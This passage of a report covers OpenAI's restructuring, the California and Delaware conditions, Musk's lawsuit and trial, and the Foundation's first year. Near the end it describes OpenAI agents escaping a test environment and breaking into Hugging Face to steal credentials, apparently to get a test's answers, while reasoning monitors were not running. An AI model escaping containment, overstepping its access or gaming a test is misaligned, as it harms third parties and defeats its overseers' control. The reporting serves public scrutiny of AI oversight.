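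In return, the charity gave up its claim to every dollar above the cap. Under the April 2023 terms, it would have received $6.08 billion of the first $275 billion that the company paid out, and everything beyond that. On those figures, the old arrangement would give the charity more than a 26% share once total payouts passed about $363 billion. The real threshold would have been much higher, because the cap was due to rise every year and later investors also had claims. The exchange therefore leaves the charity better off unless OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable, which is the situation the cap was designed for.

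It also lost its right to govern AGI. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft's licence now covered AGI models, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

### Two agreements with two states

OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October, and Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection" the next day with largely the same conditions. Both states agreed not to oppose the deal, but neither approved it as such.

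California's memorandum works like a contract, though it sets no penalties. A court in San Francisco settles disputes, and it ends only if both sides consent in writing. Bonta promised not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information, so he could reopen the matter if it had misled him.

The only parties are the attorney general and the charity, so members of the public probably can't sue under it. The company isn't a party either, although most of the conditions are about its behaviour. California would probably have to take the charity to court for failing to make the company comply. (The lawyer who signed for the charity was a deputy general counsel of one of OpenAI's operating companies.)

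### The shares that choose the directors

The Foundation holds special "Class N" shares in the company. While it keeps them, it alone appoints the company's directors, however small its ordinary stake becomes. The company also needs the Foundation's approval to change its mission, to be sold or to issue almost any new shares that could vote for directors. The Foundation can enforce these rights as a shareholder, and the attorneys general can sue the Foundation's directors if they neglect or misuse those rights.

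Both states' terms give the Foundation sole power to appoint directors, but not sole power to remove them. Under the company's certificate, which *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* cites, two-thirds of the shareholders can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. If each share carries one vote, the Foundation's 26% was too small to block a removal alone when the restructuring closed. But the Foundation and Microsoft together held 53%, so other investors would have needed Microsoft's help to remove directors against the Foundation's wishes. Investors can't choose the replacements, so they can punish directors but not take over the board. A director considering an expensive safety decision might still worry about being removed.

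The Foundation's board could also give up the Class N shares. California left that decision to the board, nearly all of whose members also sit on the company's board. Investors might ask the Foundation to give up the shares when OpenAI goes public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner.

### Decisions about safety and security

A PBC's directors usually balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests, but on "safety and security issues" OpenAI's certificate requires its directors to consider only the mission. This rule is in the article on public benefit, which the company can't amend without the Foundation's approval. The Foundation could sue as a shareholder if the directors broke this rule, and the attorneys general could act if the Foundation failed to do its duty.

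The rule is easier to get around than it looks because neither state's terms define a safety or security issue. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* gives lobbying as an example of an activity where profit could conflict with the mission but the rule doesn't clearly apply.

The mission is also open to interpretation. OpenAI has argued since 2018 that it must stay at the cutting edge to protect humanity. A director could sincerely believe that a quick release serves the mission because a less careful rival would otherwise win. That director would have considered only the mission, and it would be very hard to prove in court that money was the real reason.

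The Safety and Security Committee is a more concrete protection. It belongs to the Foundation, and it can make the company reduce a risk or stop a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The company had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The Foundation could sue if the company breached that contract, and California receives a copy of it.

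OpenAI has not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers. The Foundation may change those powers as long as it tells California beforehand. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is the only member who has to stay off the company's board, but he may attend its meetings and must receive the information its directors get.

Kolter and his colleagues are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. Under the memorandum, the company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The term is strong as written, but any staff the company lent to the Foundation would be checking their own employer.

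### A second separate director, and advance notice

The Foundation had until 28 October 2026 to have a second director who served only on its board. This is among the easiest conditions to check, and California could go to court over a missed deadline. But two directors can't outvote the rest, and neither state required the second to know anything about AI safety. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, provided with help from the company's own compliance chief.

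The Foundation must also give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside the state. An incomplete notice doesn't meet this requirement. California's attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

To block a change, the attorney general would have to find a problem and persuade a judge within about three weeks of receiving notice. The list also leaves out decisions that could matter just as much, such as releasing a dangerous model. For those, California relies mostly on regular meetings with OpenAI and a report the company must publish every year.

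California required the company to publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use, while Delaware announced that the company would use those principles. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* welcomes this but points out that the Charter's promise to stop competing would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation.

### Control in 2015, 2019 and 2025

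| Question | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the laboratory? | The charity's board | The charity's board, through a general partner it owned | The company's board, though the Foundation's safety committee can halt releases |
| Who chose the people in charge? | The charity's directors elected one another | The same | The Foundation appoints the company's directors; it or two-thirds of shareholders can remove them |
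| What came first? | The charity's purpose | The mission, ahead of profit | The mission alone on safety and security; otherwise a balance with other interests |
| What could investors earn? | There were none | Returns up to a cap | Unlimited returns |
| Who would govern AGI? | The charity | The charity, with AGI excluded from Microsoft's licence | The company, with AGI included in Microsoft's licence |
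| What could the attorneys general police? | The whole laboratory | The company, through the charity's control of it | The Foundation's use of its powers, and the agreed conditions |

### Were the conditions enough?

Jennings said she had secured a structure "that requires primacy for safety and security". California Attorney General Bonta made a similar claim in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), adding that charitable assets would be used for their intended purpose and that OpenAI would stay in California. Senator Chris Coons was "thrilled" that a nonprofit would remain in control while the company got the flexibility to compete, according to his office's *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025).

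Both states also had a lot to lose if OpenAI left. California's memorandum opens with several paragraphs about jobs, tax revenue and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to the state's economy. Coons praised the deal for strengthening Delaware's position in corporate governance. These interests gave the attorneys general a reason to settle, though that isn't evidence that they were too lenient.

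The campaigners behind the open letter called the result a "substantial improvement" on the December plan but said it was still contrary to the charity's mission. They thought the states might supervise OpenAI more closely than before. The attorneys general had always had the power to look into the charity's affairs, and now they also had a schedule of meetings and a list of specific promises.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. He overlooks the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, although Altman's reinstatement days later supports his point. The Foundation has similar formal powers today, and nearly all its directors now also have duties to the company's shareholders.

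Ebrahim also objects that the directors can hardly oversee themselves. The charity's Class N shares let it appoint the whole board, so his claim that it gave up nearly three-quarters of its control by keeping only 26% of the shares is less convincing. He prefers the example of Health Net, a Californian health insurer that became a for-profit company in 1992. Regulators made it transfer 80% of its equity to a separate foundation. OpenAI's lawyers had already rejected comparisons with health insurers and hospitals, arguing that those cases relied on laws written for health care and that OpenAI's charity wasn't converting into a company.

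Their legal point may be right, but Health Net's foundation was a separate organization, and California and Delaware did not require the same of OpenAI's. They left the same people in charge of both the foundation and the company, and kept the right to intervene. Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". The conditions have no end date, so enforcing them will also depend on whether later attorneys general are as willing to sue.

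## Musk's lawsuit and the 2026 trial

In February 2024, months before Delaware's attorney general opened her review, Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California state court. He accused them of breaking a founding agreement to build AI openly and for the public. He withdrew the case in June, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, and gave no reason. On 5 August he sued again, this time in federal court.

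In November he expanded the new case to 26 claims. He added Microsoft and Hoffman as defendants, and Zilis and xAI, the AI company he had started in 2023, as plaintiffs. He also named California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a defendant, because Bonta had not responded to a request to join Musk's side.

### What the judge wrote before the trial

Musk asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI's conversion while the case continued. At a hearing in February 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers criticized the request as too broad but added that "something is going to trial in this case" (Law360, *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit*, 2025). She denied the injunction a month later (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025).

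The judge took the claim about the charity much more seriously than the antitrust claims. Musk's evidence was a set of emails and some later social media posts. Beyond the emails, she wrote, "no contract or gifting document with terms and conditions exists". She found the emails "highly suggestive", but OpenAI had evidence that Musk himself had considered making it a for-profit. She called his chance of winning "a toss-up".

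The judge also wrote that Altman and Brockman had made "foundational commitments" not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She wrote this while deciding whether a temporary order would be fair, more than a year before any witness testified at trial. She thought using the public's money to fund a charity's conversion into a for-profit would do irreparable harm. But Musk had just offered $97.4 billion for the charity's assets, which in her view undermined his claim of harm. She offered a quick trial on the core claims and put off the rest.

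Musk had also argued that OpenAI's public statements about benefiting humanity misled him. In May 2025 Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his California false advertising claim because he had "helped author" those statements (Tushnet, 2025, *Court holds Elon Musk couldn't be deceived by statements he coauthored*). After that, his case depended mainly on what the founders had told one another in private. In October, the judge made him choose between two overlapping claims, and he dropped the one for breach of an implied contract, so the jury would not have to decide whether the founders had made a contract.

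At a hearing on 7 January 2026, the judge said there was "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about keeping the nonprofit structure, according to Reuters' *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion can head to trial* (2026). Eight days later she sent the case to trial. Her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* described the founders' core principles as public benefit, no private gain and an aim to open-source the technology. It left out the certificate's qualifier "when applicable", which she had quoted in 2025, and so made the open-source aim look firmer than it was.

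### Why a donor could sue

OpenAI argued that Musk had no right to sue, since donors usually can't enforce a charity's promises, but Gonzalez Rogers disagreed. In 1964, California's Supreme Court let people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust sue, partly because it was impractical to leave all enforcement to the attorney general. In 2005, another California court let a donor sue over a professorship in heart and chest surgery that UCLA had failed to fill with a qualified person. Under a 2012 restatement of trust law, which California courts often consult, donors who create a charitable trust may sue to enforce it.

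OpenAI also pointed out that Musk had given it the money indirectly, through YC's charity and then through donor-advised funds. Donors to these funds give up legal ownership of their money but can advise where it goes. The judge thought accepting this argument would make many charitable trusts harder to enforce.

Her ruling helps donors who attach conditions to their gifts. But state courts don't have to follow a federal judge's reading of California law, and OpenAI could challenge it again if Musk appeals.

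### The three claims

Musk's fraud claims also survived the January ruling, but the jury considered only two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman and one against Microsoft. The American Bazaar (2026) reported a cutoff date for each claim. Musk had sued too late if he discovered, or should have discovered, the alleged wrong before that date.

| Claim | What Musk had to prove | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
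| Breach of charitable trust | He meant to create a trust, gave money to it for a charitable purpose, and the defendants broke its terms | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | The defendants received a benefit at his expense and unjustly kept it | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting a breach of fiduciary duty (Microsoft) | Microsoft actually knew of the breach and gave substantial help | 14 November 2021 |

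The first date is three years before Musk filed the federal case, and the second is two years before he filed it. The third is three years before he added Microsoft to the case.

For his charitable trust claim, Musk said he had given his roughly $38 million on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. As evidence, he cited his 2015 remark that governance was critical, made after Altman asked him for $30 million over five years. The remark shows that he cared how OpenAI would use the money, but it doesn't mention either condition.

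Musk's side also relied on the 2015 message proposing a "pure play" nonprofit. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that Altman wrote it, but The Verge's list of exhibits attributes it to Musk. The authorship matters because Altman would have been telling a donor what the money would pay for, whereas Musk would have been making a suggestion that the others may not have accepted.

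Musk had better evidence of what happened to the charity afterwards. In 2019 OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the for-profit. That year it also gave Microsoft an exclusive one-year licence to sell one of its models, which OpenAI could not open-source during that time. In February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out, Altman shared plans with Microsoft for a new structure, with one objective being to "[r]emove [the] Nonprofit from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". So OpenAI was already considering ending the charity's control almost three years before it announced such a plan, partly for tax reasons. It would have dealt with the tax risk by removing the charity from control instead of limiting the investors.

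OpenAI's main defence was that Musk had donated for its general purposes, which doesn't create a trust. Gonzalez Rogers thought the distinction was harder to draw. A gift to a university "to support medical research" can create a trust even though the university does medical research anyway. But a donor still has to show that he specified the purpose, and Musk had no document in which he clearly did so. Altman and Brockman's written assurances from September 2017 also came too late to explain most of his giving. After leaving the board in February 2018, he gave just under $10 million, all of it for rent.

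**Unjust enrichment.** Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Musk's lawyers also presented evidence that Altman owned more than $1.65 billion of shares in companies such as Helion Energy and Cerebras, which had made multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI.

To measure the gains, Musk's expert, C. Paul Wazzan, estimated that 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value came from Musk's contributions. He based this partly on Musk's donations, which made up roughly 60% of those in OpenAI's 2016 and 2017 tax filings. The judge found that he had explained his estimate adequately, but did not say she agreed with it. The estimate is hard to believe, because OpenAI built most of its value after Musk left, with $13 billion from Microsoft.

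Microsoft could be liable for its alleged help only if it had more than a vague suspicion, but Musk could prove its knowledge with circumstantial evidence. He had the 2022 restructuring plan, Kevin Scott's 2018 email about donors, and notes of an October 2020 meeting at which Microsoft executives discussed not wanting to "get caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning", apparently meaning OpenAI. Nadella said they needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai".

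Microsoft answered that nobody had told it of any duty to Musk. OpenAI had promised in each of its main agreements with Microsoft that it was not breaching an obligation to anyone else, and it had listed no agreement with Musk when it applied for its tax exemption. The notes suggest that Microsoft expected Musk to be unhappy, but that does not show it knew OpenAI was breaking a trust.

OpenAI also raised the defence of "unclean hands", which allows a court to refuse to help someone who has behaved badly in the same matter. OpenAI accused Musk of trying to hire away its employees to create a rival AI business.

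Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's charity, not to him. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the for-profit structure. OpenAI's lawyers said his real aim was to hurt a competitor of his own company, xAI, and the order he sought would have done that.

### Evidence the judge kept out

*Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) let OpenAI's witnesses mention that they had negotiated with the attorneys general, but not that neither official had objected to the recapitalization. Gonzalez Rogers also excluded the findings of WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal. Both decisions hurt OpenAI because it could not use the officials' lack of objection or the law firm's findings to make its conduct look better to the jury.

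Other rulings by the judge hurt Musk. She excluded a former executive's posts from May 2024 about why he had left OpenAI, because they were hearsay. She allowed evidence about xAI, since Musk's credibility and financial motives were at issue. She let Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testify that AI was powerful and risky and that companies had strong incentives to build AGI anyway, but not that the risks might become catastrophic.

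During the trial the judge repeatedly stopped both sides from arguing about AI safety, and she would not let the lawyers respond to jurors' questions about it. She told the lawyers that there might one day be a trial over AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial". With the jury out of the room, she called the trial "a gigantic irony", because Musk was warning about for-profit AI while building a for-profit AI company.

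### How the founders' accounts conflicted

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April, and Musk was the first witness. He told the jurors that OpenAI's lawyers would try to make the case complicated but that it was simple: "it's not OK to steal a charity". He said the for-profit had become "the main thing" at OpenAI. His lawyer Steven Molo argued that after 2019 the charity was little more than a shell. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the charity's stake was worth about $200 billion, making it one of the best-funded nonprofits in the world. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a charity can be rich without running the laboratory it was founded to run.

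The sharpest disagreement was over whether OpenAI had promised to stay a nonprofit. Musk said he gave money on that condition. Altman and OpenAI said nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever and that Musk knew this. Brockman denied making Musk any such commitment. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* (2026) called Brockman's journal entry of November 2017 the most damaging evidence against OpenAI. The documents support a middle position, that Altman and Brockman encouraged Musk to think OpenAI would remain a charity but never promised in writing that it always would.

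Musk and Altman also gave opposite accounts of who had betrayed the mission. Altman testified that they had started OpenAI partly because they didn't think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". He said Musk had at first demanded 90% of the for-profit (Taha, 2026, *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI*). In written records from September 2017, Musk asked for 50% to 60%. Altman said Musk later lowered his demand, so the 90% figure may come from an earlier conversation, but the article's only source for it is Altman.

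Altman added that Musk had "abandoned us" and put the company in a very difficult position. That fairly describes how Musk stopped his quarterly donations. But Musk kept paying OpenAI's rent until September 2020, by which time the company had taken $1 billion from Microsoft.

### A verdict about dates

The jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on 18 May. The judge had their verdict by 10:23, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). All nine found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the decision was legally the judge's, but she immediately adopted the finding and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

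In January she had described the dispute the jury would have to resolve. OpenAI argued that Musk had known enough for years. Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. That month Musk asked Altman to say publicly that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit. In September 2020 Musk wrote on Twitter that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft".

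Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and had told him only part of what was happening. In 2019, Altman had written to him that the investors understood "they should never expect a profit". The judge saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk how high the cap on profits was, or had told him that nearly all the charity's assets had been transferred. Musk said he understood what had happened only when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became known, around the start of 2023.

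The jurors didn't explain their reasoning, but the 2020 tweet is very hard to reconcile with Musk's account. He posted it 11 months before the earliest cutoff, and it is close to what he later alleged in court. He had also testified before the trial that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled".

Musk's best answer was that the 2023 deal was a new and much bigger breach, which he couldn't have sued over in 2020. OpenAI argued that his claims were about his donations, and that it had spent them years before the deadline.

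The jury found that Musk waited too long to bring these three claims, which was enough to defeat each of them. The Decoder reported that the jury answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form. The jury did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman broke a promise or enriched themselves unfairly, whether Microsoft knowingly helped, or whether Musk had unclean hands, as OpenAI alleged.

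Both sides claimed more than the jury had found. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jury made no finding about Musk's motives. Musk said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity", but the jury didn't find that either. He also complained that the judge had given people a licence to loot charities if they could keep it secret for a few years. But the time limit starts only when a donor has reason to suspect something, and the jury decided that Musk had reason.

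The verdict also doesn't stop California or Delaware from enforcing OpenAI's charitable purpose, since it concerned what Musk knew and when. The attorneys general would have to bring their own claims.

### The appeal and what remains of the case

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because when Musk should have known about the alleged wrong is a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. They also normally wait for the whole case to end before hearing an appeal, unless the trial judge enters a separate final judgment on part of it.

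The case had not ended, because Gonzalez Rogers had set aside the antitrust claims for a second phase, along with OpenAI's counterclaims that Musk had competed unfairly. Swift (2026) pointed out in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* that the trial may have made the antitrust claims harder to win, because witnesses spent much of it describing fierce competition in AI.

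On 26 May Swift reported that Musk's lawyers were preparing an appeal and a possible second phase. The judge had said she would put her dismissal into a short written ruling. It is unclear whether, by December 2026, she had entered a final judgment or Musk had filed his appeal.

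## OpenAI's conduct in the first year under the state conditions

The conditions that California and Delaware set in October 2025 mostly concern private matters, such as what directors consider and what the company tells its safety committee. In September 2026 the campaigners at Not For Private Gain checked all 20 terms against the public record. They judged that OpenAI was meeting five, and presumed it was meeting eight more because they had seen nothing to the contrary. They thought the restructuring was a major loss for the public, so they had little reason to judge OpenAI leniently.

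The table covers the main conditions and includes some later developments.

| Condition | What is known |
|---|---|
| The Foundation keeps the shares that appoint the company's directors | Met |
| The company publishes the Charter | Met |
| A second director sits only on the Foundation's board | Met on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline |
| The safety committee can require changes or stop a release | By May 2026 the committee had formally asked for two delays |
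| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The rule is in the company's certificate, but OpenAI has not shown how directors apply it |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | As of September, no public sign of anyone assigned to overseeing the company |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | Met if only managers count as insiders |
| Independent committees handle audit, pay and nominations | OpenAI had not confirmed by September that they existed |
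| The company reports every year on its progress towards the mission | No report by early September |

### Paul Christiano and the second separate seat

In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to the boards of both the Foundation and the company. Each runs a financial business that OpenAI profiles on its website as a customer. Zico Kolter was still the only director who sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's.

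On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the safety committee. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded a nonprofit that also works on alignment, and then joined the US government body that tests advanced AI models. He kept his government post as an adviser. The Foundation said he would recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, apparently in his government work.

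Christiano has one of 11 votes on the Foundation's board, which decides who directs the company and whether the company may change its mission. He also has a say when the safety committee considers ordering a change or stopping a release. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board. The states had required this access for Kolter, and OpenAI extended it to Christiano.

The other nine directors sit on both boards and can outvote the two of them. Christiano's seat on the much smaller safety committee probably matters more, because he understands the technical work well enough to notice when the company's answers are incomplete.

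The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that appeared in October, is harsher about the appointment. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of groups sceptical of AI, probably produced it. The site's publishers say they wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in May 2026, and the Economic Security Project announced a letter from the coalition to Bonta that month. The coalition had been asking him to investigate OpenAI since 2025, according to Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*.

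The *Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met the condition, but calls it the "bare minimum", says it was done at the last minute, and suggests it was a "PR move" after a summer of bad news about safety. The appointment came seven weeks early, which isn't really the last minute. But the order of events gives the critics some support, since OpenAI chose two finance executives in July and a safety specialist only after its agents had attacked another company.

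Christiano was a strange choice, though, if OpenAI wanted publicity. *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (Ammon News, 2026) reported that he wrote on joining that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The appointment could have been a good decision as well as a convenient one for OpenAI.

The *Report Card* has a stronger case on conflicts of interest. About two months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. These deals may be fair, but OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders can't tell how its directors handled them.

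The *Report Card* is less reliable on safety. Its summary accuses OpenAI of dissolving four safety teams after it dropped explicit references to safety from its mission in the restructuring. But OpenAI broke up one of the four, the Superalignment team, in May 2024, well before the restructuring.

### The largest charity in the country

The Foundation held assets of about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It began that year with about $14 million. On paper, it is now richer than Harvard University or the Gates Foundation.

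About $140.2 billion of this is the charity's stake in OpenAI. The other $26.8 billion is the estimated value of its rights to more shares, apparently the warrant tied to a tenfold rise in the share price. So roughly a sixth of the charity's headline wealth depends on OpenAI becoming much more valuable.

The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025. That is small next to $167 billion, but the Foundation received the shares only two months before the year ended. In March 2026 it said it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year. The technology site ITHome reported on 4 December that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out hundreds of millions.

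The OpenAI Foundation is exempt from the rule that would require a private foundation of its size to pay out over $8 billion a year. At its recent rate of approvals, it would need about 17 years to commit the $25 billion it promised in 2025.

The Foundation has reasonable excuses for a slow start. Nearly all its wealth is in the shares of one private company, and it made its first full-time hires only in March. But Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, any money the Foundation spends in the 2030s on preparing for AGI will be spent years after AGI arrives.

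The OpenAI Foundation lists grants for public health data, forecasts for small farmers, help for cities and support for community groups. Another programme, run by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, aims to make society more resilient to AI's dangers. It bears more directly on how AGI turns out than farming forecasts do, and a charity with this mission would be expected to put such work first.

OpenAI has also suggested that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake, which could cost the Foundation far more than its grants. OpenAI has not clarified whether its own contribution would come from new shares or existing ones, such as the Foundation's. If the Foundation supplied all of it, the charity would pay for a gift that benefits every other shareholder.

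### What the safety committee is known to have done

Most of the public evidence about the safety committee comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain quotes him saying the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. He said the committee had also held up other releases by asking for more information, and he recalled no pushback from the company.

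The committee has used its power to delay releases and the company complied, which is progress since 2023. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. Kolter's description would fit two short delays to finish paperwork as well as two serious interventions.

Taylor was less encouraging at the same trial. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he replied that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was right that the Foundation doesn't run a research laboratory. But Taylor, who chairs both boards, didn't mention that the committee supposed to check the company's safety work belongs to the Foundation.

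### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. They stole internal credentials and copied private code over about two and a half days. According to a letter that several state attorneys general sent to OpenAI, the agents were trying to get the answers to the test they were taking (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

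OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests before the attack. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's later statements, which Not For Private Gain collected.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI team notices that agents which should be isolated are exchanging messages, but nobody understands how serious this is |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to the tests but advise that stopping them "was not required" |
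| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then patches |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack; OpenAI realizes only afterwards that its agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces new safeguards and steps to slow its training |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run |

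OpenAI has said that the safety committee is overseeing its investigation, but not whether the committee knew about any of the earlier warnings. Either answer would mean a failure of oversight, because the committee either knew and let the tests continue, or could not intervene, however strong its powers were, because nobody had told it. The second seems more likely, since OpenAI's own staff had not grasped what the messages meant.

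Not For Private Gain says OpenAI may have broken the rule that directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. There is no public evidence that the directors decided anything here. Employees appear to have made the choices of 27 June and 7 July in the course of their work. This exposes a weakness in the condition, which governs how directors weigh a safety question but doesn't ensure that the question reaches them.

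The committee's best-known power, to stop a release, was also of little use because OpenAI had not released these models. The rule Altman proposed in 2015 had the same gap. But the states gave the committee oversight of how OpenAI develops its models, so it could have insisted on better monitoring during tests. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". A committee with its own technical staff as well as part-time directors might have found that out beforehand.

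Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organizations' systems in 2026, so OpenAI's legal structure can't be the whole explanation. But OpenAI's incident was arguably the most serious, and the company had accepted special safety conditions in return for its restructuring.

Fifteen states demanded more openness from OpenAI after the attack, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office). Bonta opened his own investigation in early September, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (Shopifreaks, 2026).

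### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI also faced complaints that it was ignoring its own written safety policies. The California law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each developer chooses what its framework contains.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May. It said it would assess each new model and give it a tier from one to three for each of four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

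In September the Midas Project, the campaign group behind the OpenAI Files, accused OpenAI of not publishing these assessments. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) found no tiers in the safety documents for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, the models OpenAI had released since May. The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

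OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it was complying. It had assessed the models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. OpenAI did publish real evaluations, and it publicly gave Astra its highest rating for cyber risk.

But this doesn't explain where the tiers are. According to the Midas Project, the older policy also has no category for loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated. OpenAI could argue that it promised only to assign the tiers, not to publish them, though that would be a weak defence under a law intended to make developers more transparent.

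The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI answered that its policy required extra safeguards only if a model both had dangerous hacking abilities and could work independently for long periods, and it believed this model could not work independently for that long. It also told Fortune (2026) that the policy's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI is responsible for that ambiguity because it wrote the policy, and in both disputes it interpreted its promises in the least demanding way.

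### California sues

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI and the Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

He sued under California's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and its public nuisance law. A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers the community, such as a factory that pollutes a river, and a court can order whoever is responsible to fix it. As its title indicates, the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* asks for an order to fix the nuisance, another restraining OpenAI's conduct, and fines.

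None of the state's allegations has been proved. The main ones are:

- **Safety statements:** OpenAI repeatedly told the public that it tested dangerous models in secure environments and watched them closely. California alleges that this was misleading, because the environment was flawed, the oversight was poor, and OpenAI broke its own internal policies.
- **Culture:** California calls the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety.
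- **Other incidents:** OpenAI allegedly admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
- **Obstruction:** Bonta's office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

The state also objects that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" safeguards while experimenting. This objection is weaker, because a developer has to test a model without its safeguards to learn how dangerous it could be. But the developer especially needs a secure environment and working monitors during such tests, and OpenAI has already conceded a good deal on that point.

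OpenAI has called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" about losing control of AI, which makes it sound like an early sign of a new danger. California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in an environment they could escape. The dates in June and July favour California's view, although their significance is much easier to see in hindsight.

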